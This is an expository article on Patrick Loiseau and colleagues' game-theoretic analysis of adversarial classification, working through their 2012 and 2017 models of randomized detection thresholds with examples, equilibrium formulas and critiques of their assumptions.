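# Patrick Loiseau's Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification

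## Attack detection as a game, and the first model of 2012

Adversarial classification is the task of telling attacks from ordinary behaviour when the attacker adapts to the detector. Examples include spam filtering, fraud detection and network intrusion detection. A classifier is a rule that labels what the defender observes, such as the words of a message or the number of logins from an address, as attack or no attack. Between 2012 and 2017, Lemonia Dritsoula, Patrick Loiseau and John Musacchio analysed the problem as a game, a situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the other does. They concluded that the defender should choose at random among detection thresholds, and that the attacker should imitate ordinary users, but only within the most rewarding attacks.

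Loiseau came to game theory after his doctorate, which he completed at ENS Lyon in 2009 on network traffic. In his French habilitation thesis, *Combining game theory and statistical learning for security, privacy and network systems*, Loiseau (2016) thanked Musacchio for taking him on as a postdoctoral researcher when he had "no clue at the time what game theory even was". He held that position in 2011 at UC Santa Cruz, where Dritsoula was a doctoral student, and moved to EURECOM, in Sophia-Antipolis, that November. He is now a research director at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, where he heads FairPlay, a team run jointly with the advertising company Criteo and the school ENSAE.

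### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Most learning algorithms assume that the data do not depend on the algorithm. Someone trains a classifier on collected examples and expects future cases to resemble them. This assumption is reasonable for data that nature generates, but it fails when the data come from a person who cares about the classifier's decision. Loiseau calls such data "strategic". He believes that neglecting the attacker's strategic nature is one of the key reasons standard methods underperform in security.

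He offers this as a belief, but experiments support it. In one that he cites, a spammer who controlled only 1 percent of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. A spammer can also defeat a filter without tampering with its training data. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) trained naive Bayes, then the usual method for filtering spam, on messages from a linguistics mailing list. Naive Bayes adds up how strongly each word points towards spam or away from it. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer added up to twenty innocent-looking words to each message, leaving the original text unchanged, the filter missed all 481. The simulated spammer knew the filter perfectly, which real spammers do not, so this result is an upper limit on the damage from such an attack.

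### A small example

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, a 2014 paper by Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, describes an attacker who tries to get into a server by guessing passwords. The numbers here are only an illustration. The attacker can guess slowly, which looks like ordinary use and brings a reward of 1, or fast, which brings 3. The defender loses whatever reward the attacker takes. The defender sets either a strict or a lax threshold on login attempts. A strict threshold catches fast guessing, and when it does, the attacker loses 4 and the defender gains 4. It also flags some ordinary users who have forgotten their passwords, and the defender loses an average of 1 to these false alarms for every attacker it faces. A lax threshold flags nobody, so every attack is a missed detection.

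| | Strict threshold | Lax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slow guessing | attacker 1, defender −2 | attacker 1, defender −1 |
| Fast guessing | attacker −1, defender 0 | attacker 3, defender −3 |

A defender whose log is full of fast guesses would pick the strict threshold and expect a payoff of 0. But the attacker responds by slowing down, and the defender gets −2. The strict threshold now catches no attackers and only annoys forgetful users, so the defender relaxes it. The attacker then speeds up again and the defender tightens the threshold, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

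The stable outcome is a pair of mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over each player's choices. If the defender uses the strict threshold half the time, fast guessing earns 3 − 4 × ½ = 1, the same as slow guessing, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. If the attacker guesses fast a quarter of the time, the strict threshold gains 4 × ¼ = 1 from detections and loses 1 to false alarms, so the defender has no preference either. The pair is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender's average payoff is −1.5, compared with −2 at best for a fixed threshold that the attacker can anticipate.

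The defender's probability of one half depends on the attacker's rewards and the detection cost, not on the cost of false alarms. If false alarms became more costly, the defender would still be strict half the time, but the attacker would guess fast more often. Loiseau sees this as the sharp difference between game theory and ordinary optimization: the defender's best rule depends on the defender's own payoff when the attacker never adapts, but on the attacker's payoff at equilibrium.

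Without false alarms, the example would be a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, a sensible player uses a min-max strategy, which maximizes their worst-case expected payoff. False alarms make the game non-zero-sum because they hurt the defender without benefiting the attacker.

### What earlier work left undone

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each side moved only once. The spammer adapted to the filter, then the filter adapted to that spammer. The adapted filter missed 93 messages, about as many as were missed before the attack. When both sides kept adapting, the contest never settled. Words that spammers had added to look innocent became signs of spam, the spammers dropped them, the words became innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium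 exists in one special case and left the general question open. Computing an equilibrium looked infeasible, since the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They also doubted that real opponents play optimally, and this doubt applies equally to the equilibria that Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio later computed.

Other researchers built classifiers for the worst case by assuming a zero-sum game against an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, considered this too pessimistic. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details and an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives, and these aims are not opposites. So Brückner and his colleagues gave each side its own costs and found conditions under which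 the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which neither side randomizes. But they fixed the form of the classifier in advance and let the learner choose only the weights in a weighted sum of features, whose sign decided the label. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, the preprint of their main paper, objected that one cannot fix the set of classifiers in advance, because the ones the defender needs depend on what the attacker wants.

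### The spy and the spammer

For their first model, in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012) simplified the problem enough to solve it exactly. The model resembles the one in *A Network Security Classification Game* by Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio (2012), where a defender watches a sequence of attacks on two servers and decides whether a spy or a spammer is behind them. The newer model ignores the order of the attacks and uses only the count.

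A network has a file server with sensitive data and a less important mail server. The defender watches one intruder for N time slots. With probability p the intruder is a spy, who targets the file server and chooses how many times to hit it, a number H between 0 and N. Otherwise the intruder is a spammer, who mostly targets the mail server and hits the file server Z times, where Z follows a fixed distribution that both players know. The spammer does not respond to the defender, so it plays the role of ordinary users in the later work. The defender chooses a threshold T and labels the intruder a spy if the file server is hit T or more times. T can range from 0, where every intruder is labeled a spy, to N + 1, where none is.

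Each hit is worth c_a to the spy, and detection costs the spy c_d. Write 1[T ≤ H] for a quantity that equals 1 when the spy reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The payoffs are then:

- Spy: c_a·H − c_d·1[T ≤ H]
- Defender: c_d·1[T ≤ H] − c_a·H − μ(T), with μ(T) = ((1 − p)/p)·c_fa·Pr(Z ≥ T)

The term μ(T) is the expected cost of false alarms, where c_fa is the cost of each false alarm. The factor (1 − p)/p appears because Dritsoula and colleagues divide the defender's whole payoff by p, which does not change any player's best choice.

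In most cases no fixed choice is stable. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio explain why in *Computing the Nash Equilibria of Intruder Classification Games*, a companion paper of the same year. The spy wants to stay just under the threshold, while the defender wants to set the threshold exactly at the spy's number of hits. That is the highest threshold that still catches the spy, and a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

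One simulation has seven slots, a spammer who hits the file server with probability 0.1 in each, c_a = 1, c_d = 15, c_fa = 23 and one spy for every four spammers. The spy starts with seven hits, and the defender sets the threshold at 7. The spy drops to six hits, the defender lowers the threshold to 6, and so on until the threshold is 2 and the spy hits only once. A threshold of 1 would catch the spy, for a gain of 15, but more than half of all spammers hit the file server at least once, so the defender would lose about 48 to false alarms. The defender therefore flags nobody, the spy goes back to seven hits, and the cycle repeats.

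### Thresholds at random

At equilibrium the defender in this simulation puts probability 1/15 on each threshold from 2 to 7. This probability has to equal c_a/c_d so that the spy gets the same expected payoff from any number of hits from one to seven. Each extra hit in that range earns the spy 1, but it also brings one more threshold within reach, which raises the chance of detection by 1/15 and lowers the spy's expected payoff by 15 × 1/15 = 1.

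The defender needs the high thresholds, although the spammer's average of less than one hit in seven slots might suggest concentrating on low ones. Without the threshold at 7, a spammer who had already made six hits could make a seventh with no added risk of detection.

Six thresholds get a probability of 1/15 each, for a total of 0.4. The remaining 0.6 goes to T = 8, so the defender lets everyone through more than half the time. In this example, spies are rare and false alarms carry a high penalty. In another simulation, spies make up 80 percent of intruders and c_d = c_fa = 10. The thresholds from 1 to 7 then get 1/10 each, and the remaining 0.3 goes to T = 0, where the defender flags everyone. With c_d = 7 and the other values unchanged, the thresholds from 1 to 7 get 1/7 each, which uses up all the probability. Dritsoula and colleagues say that the defender randomizes uniformly, but this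 is strictly true only when no probability is left over. Otherwise, the weights are equal except at one end.

The proof relies on the two payoffs differing, apart from the sign, only in μ(T), which the spy cannot influence. A spy who maximizes personal gain therefore also does the defender the greatest possible harm, so the defender loses nothing by assuming the worst case, as long as false alarms count only in the defender's payoff. Dritsoula and colleagues define the "defendability" of a mixed strategy as the defender's payoff when the spy responds as well as possible, and they prove that the defender maximizes it at any equilibrium. Maximizing it is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that general methods solve efficiently, but they also wanted to know what form the solution takes. If a strategy gives some threshold more probability than it needs to deter the next hit, the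 defender can move the excess one threshold up, which makes false alarms rarer without changing the spy's best result. When no such move is left, the thresholds in use form an unbroken run up to N, with any leftover probability either at the bottom of the run or at N + 1. A computer then has to try only N + 1 starting points for each of these two forms.

### The spy's truncated copy

The spy's probabilities follow from the same kind of balance on the defender's side. Raising the threshold from T to T + 1 spares the spammers who make exactly T hits and misses the spies who make exactly T hits. For the defender to be indifferent the two effects must cancel:

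Pr(H = T) = (c_fa/c_d)·((1 − p)/p)·Pr(Z = T)

Within the range that the spy uses, the spy's distribution is therefore the spammer's multiplied by a constant, which is about 6 in the simulation with rare spies. The spammer makes two hits 12 percent of the time and three hits 2 percent of the time, while the spy makes two hits 76 percent of the time and three hits 14 percent. In nearly all the remaining cases the spy makes one hit, and the spy never makes zero. The spy thus copies only the spammer's unusual days. In a larger simulation, with 50 slots and a spammer who averages 20 hits, the spy starts copying at 21 hits under the formula.

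Dritsoula and colleagues mention that the spy may put "some weight" on attacking in every slot, but this weight can exceed the weight on imitation. With 80 percent spies, the constant falls to 0.25, so imitation accounts for only a quarter of the spy's probability and attacking the file server every time accounts for the other three quarters.

### Error curves, and one number per attack

The companion paper allowed more general payoffs, with the spy's costs depending on the number of hits, and under some conditions the thresholds still formed an unbroken run. Lisý and colleagues objected that the game had no connection to how real classifiers perform. In their version, both players choose a threshold on a detector's error curve (the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve), which plots the share of attacks that the detector catches against its share of false alarms. The defender catches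 the attacker if the attacker's threshold is higher. They took 34 such curves from a real intrusion detection system and compared randomizing with the best single threshold. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender did 9 percent better on average, with a range from 0.5 to 14 percent. When the defender committed to a mixed strategy that the attacker could see, the average gain was 15 percent. These gains are worth having, but they are much smaller than the effect of a spam filter collapsing.

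Their model, like the 2012 one, still reduces an attack to one number, its intensity. Real detectors use many features together, and a defender need not use a threshold on any of them. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio had assumed thresholds in 2012, but in their 2017 paper they allowed any number of features and every possible classifier.

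## The 2017 game and why thresholds on the attacker's reward suffice

In the 2017 game, Dritsoula and colleagues derive the thresholds that were previously assumed. The defender calculates what an attacker would gain from the observed behaviour and flags the behaviour if that reward is high enough.

### The game

The defender faces one agent, who is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. Either type of agent produces an "attack vector" v, which lists every feature the defender looks at, such as a Twitter account's followers and retweets or the connections a computer opens. Ordinary users draw v from a finite set V according to a fixed distribution P_N, while the attacker chooses the vector in V with the highest payoff.

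A classifier c is any function that gives each vector a 1, for "attack", or a 0, for "not attack". It need not follow a formula or treat similar vectors alike. If the attacker chooses v and the defender chooses c, the payoffs are:

- Attacker: U_A(v, c) = R(v) − c_d·1[c(v) = 1]
- Defender: U_D(v, c) = −U_A(v, c) − k·F(c), with k = ((1 − p)/p)·c_fa

R(v) is the attacker's reward, and c_d is the detection cost. F(c) is the share of ordinary users whom the classifier flags, or the sum of P_N(v) over all vectors with c(v) = 1. The term k·F(c) is the cost of false alarms, like μ(T) in the 2012 model.

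In the formulas, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains from an attack, but the analysis does not depend on this. The defender's best classifier would be the same if the attack did some other amount of damage, because no classifier in this model can undo the damage.

### Where the assumptions fit

That last point rests on the model's most restrictive assumption, that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This is reasonable where detection comes late. A publisher of fake news earns advertising money and gets the story shared before anyone labels it false, and then loses credibility or the ability to post. The maker of a malicious app tricks users into clicking on advertisements, or collects their personal data, before the app store bans it. The detection cost is the future income lost to the ban. The defender gains from the ban because a legitimate app can show the advertisements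 instead.

Spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it does not fit this assumption, because the spammer gets nothing. Dritsoula and colleagues concede this, although they use spam filtering as an example when they introduce the game. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) called the assumption "unreasonable in many applications such as bank fraud" and replaced it.

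The detection cost is also the same for every attack. This roughly fits a ban from an app store, which costs about the same future income whatever the app did, but not tax fines, which usually depend on the amount misreported.

The game has only one type of attacker, and both players know every parameter, including p, P_N and the attacker's rewards. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) objects that such common knowledge is untenable in security, where adversaries try to conceal information.

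The players each move once, at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice before moving. The detection cost can represent lost future income, but the model leaves out behaviour that arises only in repeated play, such as cooperation under threat of later punishment.

### The proof

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper concerns Nash equilibria in mixed strategies. The attacker chooses vector v with probability α_v and the defender chooses classifier c with probability β_c. The detection probability π(v) is the total probability of the classifiers that flag v. The expected payoffs are then:

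- Attacker: Σ α_v·(R(v) − c_d·π(v))
- Defender: −Σ α_v·(R(v) − c_d·π(v)) − k·Σ P_N(v)·π(v)

Both sums run over all vectors. The defender's probabilities β_c no longer appear, because the payoffs depend on them only through π. The maker of a malicious app cares how likely the app is to be caught, not which rule catches it. The defender can therefore swap one mix of classifiers for another with the same detection probabilities without changing either player's payoff.

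The defender can achieve any detection probabilities by choosing at random among classifiers. To detect three kinds of malicious app, A, B and C, with probabilities 0, 0.3 and 0.6, the defender flags B and C together with probability 0.3, C alone with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. In general, the defender sorts the vectors v by their desired detection probability π(v) and starts with a classifier that flags everything, which is used with the lowest of these probabilities. Each later classifier flags one vector fewer and is used with a probability equal to the difference between two neighbouring values of π. Roussillon and Loiseau give a shorter argument, in which the defender draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags v whenever π(v) ≥ t, which happens with probability π(v).

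The central step is to show that, at equilibrium, a more rewarding attack never has a lower detection probability. Assume for now that ordinary users choose every vector at least occasionally. If the attacker never uses some vector, the defender never flags it, because flagging it would catch no attacks and cause false alarms. So if the detection probability π(v) is positive, the attacker must sometimes use v, and v must give the attacker an expected payoff at least as high as any other choice.

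Dritsoula and colleagues finish this step by sorting the vectors into three cases, but one inequality is enough. Take two vectors with R(v₁) ≤ R(v₂). If π(v₁) = 0, then π(v₂) cannot be lower. If π(v₁) > 0, the attacker uses v₁, so v₂ cannot pay more:

R(v₁) − c_d·π(v₁) ≥ R(v₂) − c_d·π(v₂)

Rearranging gives

c_d·(π(v₂) − π(v₁)) ≥ R(v₂) − R(v₁) ≥ 0

and so π(v₂) ≥ π(v₁). If the rewards are equal, the argument works in both directions and the detection probabilities are equal too.

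Sorting the vectors by detection probability gives the same order as sorting them by reward, so a classifier that flags every vector from some point in the list upwards applies a threshold on reward. In the example, let the apps' rewards be 1, 4 and 7 and the detection cost 10. Each app then earns its maker 1 on average, since 4 − 10 × 0.3 = 1 and 7 − 10 × 0.6 = 1. Flagging B and C means setting the threshold at 4, flagging only C means setting it at 7, and flagging nothing means setting it above 7.

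The new mix is still part of an equilibrium. The attacker faces the same detection probabilities, so has no reason to change. The defender gets the same payoff as before, and no classifier would give a higher one.

That leaves vectors that ordinary users never choose. Flagging one of these causes no false alarms, so if the attacker used it, the defender would always flag it. The attacker would then do better with any more rewarding vector, even one that was also certain to be detected. The attacker therefore avoids all such vectors, except possibly one with the highest reward. If neither the attacker nor ordinary users choose a vector, its detection probability doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it might be higher than that of a more rewarding vector or lower than that of a less rewarding one. The defender can change it to match that of the next more rewarding vector, or set it to 1 if the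 vector has the highest reward, without giving the attacker a reason to choose that vector.

### Which assumptions the proof needs

The proof never uses the assumption that the defender gains exactly what detection costs the attacker. It requires only that the defender gain something.

With a constant detection cost, thresholds on reward would still suffice if a caught spammer lost the reward as well as c_d. The expected payoff from v would then be R(v)·(1 − π(v)) − c_d·π(v). For two messages to have the same expected payoff, the more rewarding one must still have the higher detection probability. The defender would need different probabilities from those in the 2017 paper.

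A detection cost that varies between attacks is a greater problem. Suppose a tax evader can hide 5 and risk a fine of 10, or hide 10 and risk a fine of 40. To reduce the expected gain from either to 1, the tax authority has to catch the smaller evasion 40 percent of the time and the larger one 22.5 percent. No mix of thresholds on the amount hidden can do that, because every threshold that flags the smaller evasion also flags the larger. If the fine were twice the amount in both cases, the required rates would be 40 and 45 percent, which thresholds could achieve. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that an analysis of varying costs would have to rank attacks by reward and detection cost together.

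### What the theorem saves and what it claims

Ten features that are each present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attack vectors. A classifier can label each vector in two ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ classifiers, a number with 309 digits. At most 1,025 of these classifiers are thresholds on the attacker's reward, one for each vector and one that flags nothing.

There are fewer thresholds when several attacks bring the same reward. Suppose an attacker has ten time slots and in each one can attack either of two servers or do nothing. There are 59,049 possible sequences, but if the reward depends only on how often the attacker hits each server, there are at most 66 different rewards and 67 thresholds. The defender can then ignore the order of the attacks, as in the 2012 model. This holds even if ordinary users tend to visit the servers in a particular order, because an attacker at equilibrium copies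 ordinary users' habits when choosing among equally rewarding attacks whose detection is uncertain.

By Theorem 1, for every equilibrium of the full game, there is an equilibrium of the game restricted to thresholds with the same attacker strategy and the same payoffs for both players. The detection probabilities also match for every vector that ordinary users choose. The defender therefore loses nothing by using thresholds, but does not have to use them. In the app example, the defender could flag B alone with probability 0.3, C alone with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.1. This gives the same detection probabilities as before, but flagging B while letting the more rewarding C through is not a threshold rule. Elsewhere in the paper, Dritsoula and colleagues write that the defender "uses only threshold strategies" at equilibrium, which is a stronger claim than they prove.

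### Is logistic regression suboptimal?

Logistic regression, a standard method, flags a case when a weighted sum of its features passes a cutoff, so with two features the boundary between flagged and unflagged cases is a straight line. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that a classifier with a fixed boundary shape "will necessarily be suboptimal" if the reward function has a different shape, however the defender trains it. In his lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) concluded that the defender should combine features according to the attacker's reward and "not use a known algorithm".

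Logistic regression differs from a threshold on the attacker's reward partly in where its weights come from. It learns them from past cases, which works well if attackers never change. In that case, flagging a vector v gains the defender c_d·α_v from detected attacks and loses k·P_N(v) to false alarms, so the defender should compare how often attackers and ordinary users produce each vector. Against an attacker who adapts, the defender should use the attacker's reward as the score. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a threshold on it has the same form as logistic regression, though usually with different weights. Roussillon and Loiseau acknowledge this, and write only that linear classifiers in general "may perform sub optimally".

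"May" is the better word. Scam posts on a social network, for example, earn money before moderators remove them. Suppose a post earns 5 if it contains a link or a phone number but not both. It earns only 1 if it contains neither, or if it contains both, which confuses victims. Ordinary posts are equally likely to be any of these four kinds. Let c_d = 5, c_fa = 6 and p = ½. No straight line separates the two kinds that earn 5 from the two that earn 1. The table gives the best payoff the defender can guarantee when the scammer responds as well as possible.

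| | Any classifier | Linear classifiers only |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed classifier | −4 | −5 |
| Random mix of classifiers | −3.4 | −4 |

The optimal strategy flags both rewarding kinds together with probability 0.8. The scammer then gets 1, and the defender loses 2.4 to false alarms. A defender limited to linear classifiers can flag only link posts half the time and only phone posts the other half. Each rewarding kind then gets through half the time, so the scammer gets 2.5, and the defender loses 1.5 to false alarms. If the defender must use a single linear classifier, it does best to flag nobody. In this example, being limited to linear classifiers hurts the defender as much as failing to randomize.

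If c_d and c_fa are both twice as large, linear classifiers are no longer at a disadvantage. The defender now needs to detect the rewarding posts with a probability of only 0.4. It can do this by flagging only link posts with probability 0.4, only phone posts with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.2. This mix of linear classifiers achieves the optimum of −3.4, so a mismatch between linear classifiers and a nonlinear reward does not always hurt the defender. A single logistic regression classifier would usually be suboptimal even with a linear reward, because it does not randomize.

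The shape of the boundary also depends on which features the defender supplies. Inria's tutorial *Non-linear feature engineering for Logistic Regression* uses 200 artificial data points with the same pattern as the scam posts, where a point belongs to the class if exactly one of its two features is positive. Plain logistic regression could not separate the classes. Transforming each feature separately did not help, but adding products of the features did. For the scam posts, one extra feature that marks posts with both a link and a phone number would turn the reward into a weighted sum.

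Dritsoula and colleagues did not compare against logistic regression in their experiments, so they do not estimate how much a defender would lose by using it.

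## What attacker and defender do at equilibrium

Theorem 1 narrows the defender's choice to a short list of thresholds but does not give the probability that the defender uses each one. Dritsoula and colleagues find these probabilities, and the attacker's, using a zero-sum game with the same equilibria.

### An equivalent zero-sum game

The two players' payoffs add up to −k·F(c), the penalty for false alarms. Adding k·F(c) to the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing either player's best responses. The added term depends only on the classifier, so it is the same for every attack, and the defender's payoff stays as it was. The two games therefore have the same equilibria. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) calls games of this kind "zero-sum equivalent".

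The equivalence makes the game much easier to solve. For two-player games in general, there is no known algorithm that finds a mixed equilibrium in polynomial time, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out. For zero-sum games, linear programming does it. List the distinct rewards in increasing order as r₁, …, r_n. Let β_i be the probability of using r_i as the threshold, and μ_i the expected cost of false alarms at that threshold. The defender chooses the probabilities and a number u to

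minimize u + Σ μ_i·β_i

subject to r_i − c_d·(β₁ + … + β_i) ≤ u for every i.

The probabilities, including that of flagging nobody, must add up to 1. Every threshold up to r_i flags an attack with reward r_i, so the sum in brackets is the probability of detecting that attack, and u is the most the attacker can earn on average from any attack. Solving the program therefore gives the defender's min-max strategy.

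### The equilibrium probabilities

A solver would return only numbers, whereas Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper gives formulas. The attacker uses an unbroken range of rewards that ends at the highest one. Inside that range:

- Defender: threshold r_i has probability (r_i − r_{i−1})/c_d
- Attacker: reward r_i has probability ((1 − p)/p)·(c_fa/c_d)·P_N(r_i)

Here P_N(r_i) is the share of ordinary users whose behaviour would earn an attacker r_i.

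The defender randomizes over thresholds so that the attacker is indifferent, as in the 2012 model. In that model every extra hit was worth the same, so the thresholds inside the range were equally likely. When rewards are uneven, the defender must choose a threshold more often if the jump in reward there is larger.

The attacker's formula is the 2012 one with rewards in place of hits, and it keeps the defender indifferent. It makes attacks a constant multiple of ordinary behaviour, so when the defender observes a reward inside the range, the probability that it comes from an attacker is always the same:

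c_fa/(c_fa + c_d)

At this probability, the expected gain from catching an attacker equals the expected loss from accusing an ordinary user. The formula does not contain p. If attackers become rarer, they concentrate on fewer, more rewarding attacks, and attacks still make up the same share of the observations that remain in the range.

Most classifiers learn from past data to estimate how likely an observation is to be an attack, then flag the most likely cases. At equilibrium this estimate is the same across the whole range, so the defender can't use it to decide which rewards to flag more often. The defender still has to flag higher rewards more often, because otherwise the attacker would move to them.

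The probabilities given by the formulas seldom add up to exactly 1. As in 2012, the defender puts any leftover probability either on flagging nobody or on the lowest threshold. If the defender sometimes flags nobody, the attacker follows the formula down from the highest reward and puts whatever remains on the lowest reward in the range. If the leftover probability goes to the lowest threshold, attacks with the highest reward are always detected, but the attacker still puts the remainder on that reward.

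In the borderline case where the attacker's probabilities add up to exactly 1, the defender can have many equilibrium strategies, and the attacker can have many when the defender's probabilities add up to exactly 1. In the second case, the published algorithm can put too little of the attacker's probability on the highest reward. The defender would then prefer to stop flagging that reward, so the result is not an equilibrium.

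Otherwise, the algorithm works like the 2012 search. It tries each possible start of the range with both placements of the leftover probability, keeps the valid strategy that gives the defender the highest payoff, and calculates the attacker's probabilities from the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose attacks can bring rewards of 0, 1, 2 or 3, with p = 0.2, c_d = 4 and c_fa = 2.5. Starting from the highest reward, the attacker chooses each one with 2.5 times the probability that ordinary users do, until the probabilities sum to 1. Reward 3 gets 0.125 and reward 2 gets 0.375. The same multiple would give reward 1 a probability of 0.75, but only 0.5 remains, so it gets 0.5. The defender uses threshold 2 with probability 1/4, uses threshold 3 with probability 1/4, and flags nobody with probability 1/2.

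| Reward | Ordinary users | Attacker | Detection probability | Attacker's expected payoff | Share of observations that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 1/4 | 1 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1/2 | 1 | 38% |

Every attack the attacker uses earns a payoff of 1. The defender loses that 1 and another 0.625 to false alarms, for a payoff of −1.625. The defender is indifferent about flagging observations with reward 2 or 3, where 38 percent are attacks, and prefers not to flag those with reward 1, where the share is lower.

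The best fixed classifier flags only reward 3. The attacker responds by taking reward 2 every time, so the defender loses 2 to the attack and 0.5 to false alarms, for a payoff of −2.5. Flagging rewards 2 and 3 would limit the attacker to reward 1 but raise the loss from false alarms to 2, for a payoff of −3.

The defender does not need to know c_fa exactly, because any value between 2 and 5 gives the same mix of thresholds and the same attacker payoff of 1. The fraction of attackers, p, is often hard to estimate, but any value from about 11 to 24 percent also leaves the mix unchanged. If c_fa is exactly 5, the defender gets −2.25 at every equilibrium, while the attacker can get anything from 1 to 2. The equivalence with a zero-sum game fixes only the defender's payoff, because the attacker's imaginary bonus varies with the defender's strategy.

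### The experiment with one feature

Dritsoula and colleagues computed equilibria for several sets of parameters, using simulated ordinary users and no real attack data. In the main single-feature experiment, an attacker can hit a server up to 100 times and earns a reward of 1 per hit. An ordinary user has 100 chances to access the server and takes each with probability 0.2, averaging 20 hits. The other parameters are c_d = 120, c_fa = 140 and p = 0.2.

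By the formulas, the attacker's range starts at 23 hits. From 24 hits upwards, the attacker copies ordinary users' distribution, scaled up by a factor of about 4.7. The defender uses thresholds from 24 to 100, choosing each threshold inside that range with probability 1/120, and flags nobody 36 percent of the time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* then tests a higher reward per hit. The attacker's payoff rose, the defender's fell, and the attacks became more aggressive. The paper compares this to click fraud, in which a website owner can fake clicks on cheap advertisements to avoid attention or on expensive ones to earn more. In the extreme case, according to the paper, the attacker always attacks at full strength and accepts certain detection.

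This change is abrupt and does not require an extreme reward. Until the reward per hit reaches about 1.56, the attacker's distribution of hits stays the same, because the defender can raise the probability of every threshold in proportion. Beyond that point, the threshold probabilities already sum to one, so the defender cannot raise them all further. At a reward of 1.8, the attacker almost stops imitating ordinary users and makes all 100 hits more than 99 percent of the time. Detection is then certain, but the attacker still earns 180 − 120 = 60.

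Raising c_fa also helps the attacker. The defender moves to higher thresholds to spare ordinary users, and the attacker moves to more rewarding attacks. The attacker's payoff rises in steps, because it changes only when the range starts at a different reward. In the worked example, it jumps from 1 to 2 as c_fa passes 5. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that a rough estimate of c_fa is enough for the attacker.

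### The experiment with two features

The second experiment concerns whether a defender should pay to collect another feature. An attacker can hit a valuable server zero, one or two times, earning 1 per hit, while scanning the rest of the network for other targets. The scan earns 2 if it is careful and few connections fail, or 4.1 if it is aggressive and many fail. Ordinary users access the server with probability 0.3 in each of two time slots, and 20 percent of them have a high rate of failed connections. Both c_d and c_fa are 1, and p is again 0.2.

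In the first scenario, the defender sees only the number of hits. In the second, the defender also sees the failure rate and adjusts the classifier to the attacker's unchanged behaviour. In the third, the attacker discovers this and responds, while the defender keeps the same classifier. In the fourth, both players know that the defender sees the failure rate, and they play an equilibrium.

Dritsoula and colleagues found that the defender did better in the second scenario than in the first, but lost most of that gain once the attacker responded. At the new equilibrium, the defender was still better off than without the feature. They conclude that the most useful feature is one the attacker does not know about.

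The table below shows the payoffs for the stated parameters. The first scenario has many equilibria, and the table uses the one in which the attacker hits the server once 64 percent of the time and twice 36 percent of the time.

| Scenario | Whom the defender flags | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hits only | Anyone with two hits | 5.1 | −5.46 |
| 2. Secret new feature | Anyone with a high failure rate and at least one hit | 4.46 | −4.87 |
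| 3. Attacker responds | As in scenario 2 | 5.1 | −5.51 |
| 4. New equilibrium | Anyone with a high failure rate and two hits | 5.1 | −5.17 |

In the third scenario, the defender does slightly worse than before acquiring the feature. In the second, the defender's gain from keeping the feature secret also depends on the attacker's starting point. If the attacker already hits the server twice every time, the defender does no better with secrecy than at the new equilibrium.

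The parameters chosen for this experiment limit what it can show about deterrence. An aggressive scan earns the attacker 2.1 more than a careful one, while the penalty for detection is only 1, so the attacker prefers the aggressive scan even when detection is certain, and the new feature cannot change that. At the new equilibrium the attacker earns as much as before, and the defender gains only by flagging 1.8 percent of ordinary users instead of 9 percent. If the penalty had been above 2.1, the feature could also have made careful scanning worthwhile.

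The defender does not randomize at equilibrium here either. The attacker gains exactly as much from each extra hit as it loses from being detected, so a fixed rule is enough to remove the benefit of the second hit. The claim in the 2017 paper's introduction that the defender "must randomize" is true for most parameters, but not all.

### How far the min-max guarantee reaches

Real attackers may not play equilibrium strategies. Dritsoula and colleagues point to research on professional athletes, who randomize much as the theory predicts, and suggest that the athletes learn this from their opponents' habits rather than by calculation. Their better argument is that the defender's strategy is min-max, so no attacker, however it behaves, can push the defender's expected payoff below its equilibrium value. In the worked example, the defender gets −1.625 against any attack that earns 1, 2 or 3,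 and −0.625 against an attack that earns nothing.

This guarantee holds even against an automated script that attacks without regard to the defender, but the strategy that provides it can be a poor response to a predictable attacker. If a script always took reward 3, a defender who always flagged that reward would get 0.5 instead of −1.625. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest first identifying attackers with consistent patterns, then using the equilibrium strategy against the rest.

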